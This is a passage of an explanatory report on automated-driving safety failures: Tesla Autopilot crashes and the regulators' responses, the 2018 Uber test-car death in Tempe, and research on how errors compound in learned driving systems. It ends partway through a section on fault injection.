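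The NTSB again blamed overreliance on automation, along with the truck driver's failure to give way. The evidence about the Tesla driver's state of mind is weaker here than at Williston. He was not texting or on a call, and a lack of torque on the steering wheel doesn't show where he was looking. But the truck was clearly visible to the car's forward camera, and he neither braked nor steered.

The road was clearly outside Autopilot's intended domain, with 34 side roads and private driveways in five miles. As at Williston, Autopilot worked wherever it could detect adequate lane markings.

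### What the NTSB asked for and how Tesla answered

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers stop Level 2 systems from operating outside the conditions they were designed for, and find a better way to detect whether a driver is engaged. The other five companies replied with their plans. As of February 2020, Tesla had not formally answered either recommendation.

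From September 2016, Tesla disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart if a driver received three sets of alerts. After the Mountain View crash, it shortened the time before the first alert to about 10 seconds at 90 mph and 60 seconds at 25 mph. European rules required a first warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there complied. Tesla therefore had no technical need to choose longer limits in the United States.

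Tesla disagreed with restricting Autopilot to certain roads. It told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. It considered Autopilot safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control. That position fits SAE International's definition of Level 2, but it relies on drivers staying attentive, which the crashes had called into question. The NTSB replied that misuse was foreseeable and that Tesla's design depended on drivers never losing attention.

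A road restriction works even when the driver is distracted, which is a large advantage over any form of driver monitoring. It would have kept Autopilot switched off on the roads at Williston and Delray Beach. Those drivers might still have crashed, but they would have been steering for themselves. A restriction would probably have made no difference at Mountain View, unless it also covered roads with faded lane markings.

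The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers build in such restrictions. NHTSA answered that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it found a defect trend. The NTSB listed this inaction among the factors that contributed to the Delray Beach crash. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring and then make them compulsory. No US standard existed at the time.

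### The 40% claim

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its track tests confirmed that the Tesla's emergency braking did not respond effectively to crossing traffic. But a car from another maker did no better, and the agency reasoned that the systems had performed as designed.

In the closing report, NHTSA also used mileage and airbag data supplied by Tesla to calculate that the crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, from 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles to 0.8. Tesla went on to cite this figure for years.

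Even taken at face value, this comparison of cars before and after they received Autosteer didn't separate miles driven with it switched on from miles driven with it off. In 2018 NHTSA itself called the comparison cursory and said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was.

Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small research firm, sued to obtain the data and published its own analysis in 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The firm found that for many of the 43,781 cars, Tesla's records didn't show exactly how far the car had travelled when Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had left out the miles it could not assign to the period before or after installation, and most of these belonged to cars with little recorded driving before installation. A crash rate is crashes divided by miles, so leaving out these miles inflated the "before"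 rate and produced an apparent improvement.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage for both periods, and their crash rate rose by 59% after installation. Tesla objected that the firm had thrown out most of the cars. That is a fair reason not to treat the 59% as a measure of Autosteer's effect, because the cars with complete records may not have been typical. The number of crashes was also small. But the objection doesn't make the 40% figure valid, because that figure depended on counting unknown miles as zero. The data could not show whether Autosteer had made the cars safer or more dangerous.

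The regulator also relied on information from the company it was checking. Outside analysts needed two years and a lawsuit to find the mistake.

### NHTSA's second investigation

NHTSA opened another inquiry in August 2021 because crashes involving Autopilot had accumulated, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. In several of the first cases, Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The agency upgraded the inquiry to EA22-002 in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024.

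In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reports reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the evidence was insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 followed three patterns:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
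- In 145, the car lost grip and left the road, often in the wet.
- In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted off the road.

Tesla's torque sensing required drivers to show they were paying attention by applying a little force to the wheel, but slightly more force turned Autosteer off, so drivers could switch it off by accident. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines in detail 55 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs, 43 of which happened less than five seconds after the override.

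Of the three patterns, only the frontal collisions caused deaths, with 14 people killed in 13 crashes. For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators had enough data to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. It would have been visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable logs, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

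In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, much as a Tesla had in Williston seven years earlier.

NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement. It compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak driver monitoring with software that would operate almost anywhere. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems tested paused and then resumed. The agency thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

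These numbers don't give a crash rate. Tesla mostly learned of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only about 18% of police-reported crashes set off airbags. The crash data also exclude cases where a driver looked up and braked in time. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence of how drivers failed as a check on Autopilot, but much less evidence of how often they failed.

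### The recall and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering all its models with any version of Autopilot. The company accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that strengthened the warnings and, according to the recall wording quoted by Teslarati, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. The NTSB had asked in 2017 for Autosteer to be confined to the roads Tesla had designed it for, but the update did not do this.

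NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the same day it closed EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, as well as concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the fix required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it, which made it a much weaker safeguard against inattentive drivers.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or about 99%, had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers changed their behavior. A separate investigation into how Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software performs in poor visibility had grown to cover 3.2 million cars by March 2026, according to Mint's *Tesla gets reprieve as US safety regulator rejects plea*.

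### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A jury in Miami had to decide how to divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla, which had relied on him to supervise Autopilot.

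The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had been careless, but they argued that Tesla had sold a defective product because the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored them poorly and promoted the system in ways that encouraged too much trust. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding crash data, which their expert later recovered from the car's computer.

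Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, and he had admitted responsibility from the start. The company said no car of the time could have prevented the collision, and it denied hiding the data.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but Tesla could still appeal.

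Because McGee was pressing the accelerator, his crash is a less clear-cut case against Autopilot's braking than the three crashes the NTSB investigated. But that doesn't weaken the complaint about where Tesla let the system run or how it checked that the driver was watching.

### Can a warned driver keep watching?

In all these disputes, Tesla argued that it tells drivers what to do. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Drivers had to accept an on-screen notice before enabling Autosteer, and every time they turned on Autopilot, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

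The Mountain View driver knew all this. His wife recalled someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. He also knew where it went wrong on his commute. More information would hardly have helped him, because the difficulty lies in watching a machine day after day when it nearly always works correctly, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

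Later experiments support her. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several simulated flight tasks at once, one of them handled by automation that sometimes failed. People caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But they monitored the automation well when that was their only task. This result gives Tesla's position some support, since a driver who does nothing but watch the road may be a decent check for a while. It also suggests that a second task, such as a phone game, is especially harmful when the automation seems dependable.

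Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, studied 290 times that drivers in real Teslas switched from Autopilot to manual control. Drivers looked away from the road more before the switch than after it. The study didn't measure crashes, and drivers may choose to take over at moments that demand more attention anyway.

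Better monitoring can recover some of that attention if it acts quickly. The NTSB cites NHTSA research in which drivers were more attentive when prompts came after two seconds of disengagement rather than seven. NHTSA also found that most crash situations leave a driver less than three seconds to notice and react. A timer set in minutes, or even tens of seconds, is too slow for such hazards, and at best drivers learn from it to touch the wheel. A camera with a two-second limit would probably have alerted the Mountain View driver to look up from his game before the car had fully left its lane.

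## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

Tesla relied on its customers to supervise Autopilot. Uber hired and trained people to supervise the test cars it was using to develop a driverless car, but this failed too. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes hers as the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

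The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the system as intended for Level 4 automation on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Because the software was unfinished, an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

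Most of the evidence about the software comes from Uber, which gave investigators its recorded data and a playback of the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists a senior Uber manager and a Volvo adviser in the group that examined the system, as the board's party system allows. Investigators compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's modules and found them consistent. Only Uber's data showed how the software had classified Herzberg, but there is little reason to doubt that record because it reflects so badly on Uber.

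### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road. The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. When its radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb and the car was about 350 feet away. This table condenses the NTSB's timeline. "Other" was Uber's label for an unknown object.

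| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
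| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually |
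| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly in the last second and a half before the impact because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

### Why the software never predicted her path

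Uber's software predicted an object's movement from a goal typical of its class and from the places where the sensors had already detected it (its tracking history). It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's history and treated it as new. At 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, the classification changed from "other" to "vehicle". With no history, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. That classification lasted long enough for the software to combine a little history with the usual goal of a vehicle, and it predicted that Herzberg would travel up the left lane. The classification soon changed again, and the software stopped using that history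 too.

The software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would move along the left lane, and for four seconds neither prediction placed her in the car's path. She was walking across the road at roughly 5 or 6 feet a second, judging by the lane widths. The sensors had measured her successive positions, and a line through them would have led into the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it changed its classification of her.

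At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. That made sense only if she was standing still, but she was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later the plan was impossible, and the error had grown because the software had also lost that time.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but even correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only from their measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

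Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there, but its software was not designed to anticipate jaywalkers. The company trained its operators to deal with them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### One second without braking

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Its response then depended on a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 0.71 g, and a maximum "jerk", the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would mean exceeding either limit.

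In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

If the danger remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

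This last rule, which made the car brake least when a collision was certain, is difficult to defend. Uber's concern about false alarms gives some support to a short delay, and the NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. But by the end of the delay the software had confirmed the hazard, so false alarms were a much weaker reason to keep holding back.

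The NTSB's final report shows that the system could brake fairly hard, but only after the delay and only if braking would prevent the crash. Early accounts described a simpler design. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, repeats Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

### How far the car needed to stop

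A rough calculation shows how much the limits and the delay mattered. At 43 mph, a car covers 19.2 metres every second. Under constant braking, its stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

- at Uber's limit of 7 m/s²: 19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres
- at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road: 19.2² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 20 metres

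Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at that point could have stopped it about 2 metres short of her. Braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, and the impact energy to about a fifth.

Both figures assume the brakes reach full strength instantly, which the jerk limit prevented. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left.

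| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g, immediately | 20 m | Stops just short |
| 7 m/s², immediately | 26 m | 17 mph |
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 39 m | 34 mph |

If Uber had removed the one-second delay but kept the limits on jerk and braking, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph. The jerk limit prevented more slowing than the braking limit did.

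These are only estimates. They ignore the time brakes take to respond, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the 2-metre margin. They also assume Herzberg was standing still, although a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

Predicting her path earlier would have helped most. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her a bicycle. By the same method, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with both limits in force. The limits decided the outcome only because the software detected the danger so late.

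### Volvo's own emergency brake

The XC90 came from the factory with a separate system, marketed as City Safety, that could warn the driver about pedestrians and cyclists and brake for them. The system worked whenever a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's experimental software took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. And if both systems sent a braking command, the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one over the other.

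Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

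Those results are impressive, but they come from Volvo, which made the system. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian and cyclist functions also worked only up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling at between 43 and 45 mph until just over a second before impact.

Tests by other organisations support the same conclusion. Thatcham Research in the UK drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, which avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. There is good evidence that City Safety would at least have softened the impact, although the figure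 of 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

City Safety was also more independent of Uber's software than anything else on the car. A different company had built it, it did not rely on Uber's classifications, and it could apply the brakes itself. Switching it off was legal. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) points out that no federal standard required a minimum level of collision avoidance. Uber and Volvo had solved both technical obstacles by the time testing resumed nine months later. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, and the companies worked out which system's braking command would take priority in which circumstances.

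### The operator and the empty seat

With City Safety off and the software holding back its braking, Vasquez was the only remaining safeguard. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

A camera in the cabin recorded where the safety driver was looking. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the previous lap, on the same stretch of road as the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

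Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators logged events, but the tablet recorded no input from her around that time. Her lawyers later argued, according to NHPR, that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. The cabin camera could not see the bottom of the console, but she was looking away from the road in either account.

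The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. Streetlights lit the road, and Herzberg was in plain view throughout. The dashboard video makes the scene look much darker than it looked to investigators who visited at the same hour. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Because a driver might have noticed Herzberg earlier, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

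*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. An operator who was already watching the road would not have needed to, but one who waited for the car's alert would have had 0.2 seconds to respond, so the alert came too late for the operator to help.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, with a simpler tablet for logging, and told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training in the passenger-seat role and began working alone that October.

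The second employee's main task was not to watch for hazards, so that person might not have seen Herzberg. But a colleague in the next seat would have been a second observer and would have made it much harder for the driver to spend a third of the trip looking down. By removing that colleague, Uber weakened its defence against automation complacency, increased the driver's workload and gave the driver another reason to look away from the road.

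At least one manager had objected. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned senior managers that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, according to a leaked email reported by Fortune (2018). He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

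Uber's records are less alarming. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The two accounts may not conflict, because Miller also complained about damage caused by operators, and the 37 incidents exclude manual driving.

### What Uber's managers could have seen

The cabin camera's recordings could have exposed the problem well before the crash. Uber's managers had access to them but checked them infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

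When managers did look at the recordings, they caught operators breaking the rule against using phones, 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's policy treated using a phone while operating a vehicle as a "critical" offence that led to dismissal, but the company dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Managers should have realized from those cases that operators were not reliably watching the road. But the company switched to a single operator per car during the same period.

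Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled safety as an additional duty. Even a capable manager would have struggled to provide an independent check while responsible for both keeping the test cars running and deciding whether the testing was too dangerous.

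The NTSB found similar neglect in Uber's drug testing. The company didn't follow its own policy, which called for tests before employment, at random and after crashes. Vasquez had never taken one, even after Herzberg's death. A police specialist who examined her at the scene found no grounds to test her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor in the crash.

### No approval needed in Arizona

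Arizona did not review Uber's plans before testing began. A 2015 order by the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission to test. On 1 March 2018, a little over two weeks before the crash, a new order required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. But the state had no process for verifying these statements, and the requirement did not apply to Uber because its cars carried an operator.

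California, by contrast, required a permit, operator training and annual reports of how often the automated system disengaged. The NTSB thought an application process could have made testing in Arizona safer, particularly if companies had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. A reviewer who asked about this would have had a good chance of noticing that hardly anyone watched the cabin video.

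A permit alone would have been less likely to expose the software fault. Uber was also testing in San Francisco, and its whole fleet of these Volvos used the same system. California's process had apparently not led the company to change how the software handled tracking history. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules made testing safer.

### Herzberg's part and the prosecution

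Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, so Arizona law required her to yield to cars. The median had signs telling pedestrians not to cross, but also a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The NTSB could not determine whether she had failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, but it listed her crossing as a contributing factor.

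The hazard was a common one. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between junctions and nearly 75% in the dark. He called the crash predictable and avoidable. A company testing cars on city streets at night should expect some pedestrians to break the rules and some to be impaired.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and that Arizona's insufficient oversight also contributed. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 but declined to charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

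The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. Both arguments have some merit. Vasquez knew the rule about phones and broke it for much of the trip. But Uber had removed or disabled the other safeguards, and it had evidence that operators broke that rule. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

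### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. It had changed nearly every safeguard that had failed:

- The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
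- Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even if it could only soften a crash.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- Each car carried two employees again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Uber created a safety department, separate from the teams that developed and tested the software, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

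Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied closely, so the result shows that the known faults could be fixed but is little evidence about whether the software had others.

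Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. That is encouraging, but the cars were by then driving at 25 mph on a single short loop, so the result doesn't show that it could have removed the delay at 45 mph without more unnecessary hard braking.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued six recommendations. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated in April 2026, lists four as still open.

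| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment report from every company testing an ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports and determine whether the safeguards are appropriate | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Open, awaiting response |
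| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such a process | Closed, acceptable action |
| H-19-52 | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed, exceeds recommended action |

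A safety management system is a company-wide set of procedures for identifying risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. In an interview published by Aurora (2021), the company that had bought Uber's self-driving group, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said only five other highway recommendations since 2010 had earned the rating given to Uber. He credited the group with learning from its mistakes and promoting safety management systems across the industry.

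The recommendation asked the motor vehicle association only to inform and encourage the states, so the NTSB could close the recommendation in December 2020 without any state having changed its rules.

NHTSA refused to require the reports. In its reply to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to rate this response as acceptable, but the board did not.

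The agency had a point about evaluation, since the NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of how well a car detects and classifies objects would be hard to devise. But a regulator could have checked for many of the failures in Tempe without one. It could have asked whether Uber had a safety manager, how often anyone reviewed the cabin video and whether the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was on. The NTSB has also found that many of the self-assessment reports companies volunteered lack meaningful information about safety or the technology.

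## How a small error grows inside a driving system

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's movement history each time it reclassified her. Researchers have also studied how errors grow in driving systems generally. Some have analyzed how errors can grow when a machine learns to drive by imitation. Others have corrupted single values inside driving software to see which ones cause a crash, or compared a model's scores on recorded drives with its performance when it controls the car.

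### Learning to drive by copying

Many driving systems learn by imitation. Developers record an expert driver and train a network to choose the same action in the same situation. But the recordings contain only the situations the expert got into. A good driver rarely drifts half a metre towards the kerb, so the network sees few examples of how to get back from there. If a small mistake takes the car there, the network is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, described this as compounding error and derived an upper limit on the total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

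Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the network gets each one wrong with probability ε as long as it stays in familiar situations. Each wrong decision costs one point. In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T points, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of about ε, so the expected cost is roughly

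ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows as εT². If the network instead gets back on track within u decisions, each of its roughly εT mistakes costs at most u points, for a total of uεT. Doubling the length of the drive then only doubles the cost, whereas without recovery it roughly quadruples it.

This example assumes a network that makes ten decisions a second and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. The last three columns give the expected number of wrong decisions.

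| Length of drive | Decisions | Recovers at once | Recovers after 5 decisions | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 40 seconds | 400 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 70.5 |

A test that scored each decision separately on the expert's recordings would give the network 99.9% in every case.

The last column is a worst case that some problems do reach. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the outcome depends largely on whether the expert could recover from the same position. Almost any driver can correct a small drift in a wide lane, but even a very good one may not save a car that has slid off the edge of a mountain road.

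Their remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), is to let the network drive and record the situations it gets into. An expert labels each one with the right action, the developers add these examples to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The error rate ε is now measured on situations the network reaches, and the expected cost falls to order εT if the expert can recover quickly. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, including one that involved steering a kart from screen images, and it outperformed earlier methods. Using it on a real car is harder because someone has to let an imperfect network drive and make mistakes.

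*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) later proved that using a different formula to score mistakes during training can give guarantees that don't weaken as the task gets longer. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and brake pressures do, errors can grow exponentially even in settings that look harmless. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this, so developers also have to change the data they collect or make the network commit to several actions at a time.

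If each decision enlarges a car's sideways offset by 5%, the offset grows exponentially, from 1 centimetre to 1.3 metres after 100 decisions. If each decision instead shrinks the offset by 5%, less than a tenth of a millimetre remains. These theorems show what can happen, but not how often real cars meet such conditions.

### Corrupting one value at a time

Most mistakes inside a driving system never cause a crash. To find the ones that do, engineers deliberately corrupt a value in a running system and watch the result, a method called fault injection. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues built a fault injection tool called DriveFI and used it in simulation on two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo (*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019).

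The researchers first tested random faults, flipping one or two bits in a calculation on the graphics processor in 2,400 runs of DriveAV. About 1.9% of these faults changed a steering, throttle or brake command. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which a backup system can at least detect easily. In all, they injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and the car never came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane, the study's thresholds for a hazard.

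Fresh sensor data soon replaces most corrupted values. Driving software also combines several sensors and smooths its commands, which reduces the effect of a single corrupted value. If a fault does change the car's speed, the software can often correct it. In one run, the researchers corrupted DriveAV's throttle command for 30 frames in a row, and the car then braked until it had lost the extra speed. In an Apollo run with the same number of corrupted frames, the car had too little time to stop.

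Whether a car can absorb an error depends heavily on how much room it has. Jha and colleagues measured this as the "safety potential", δ:

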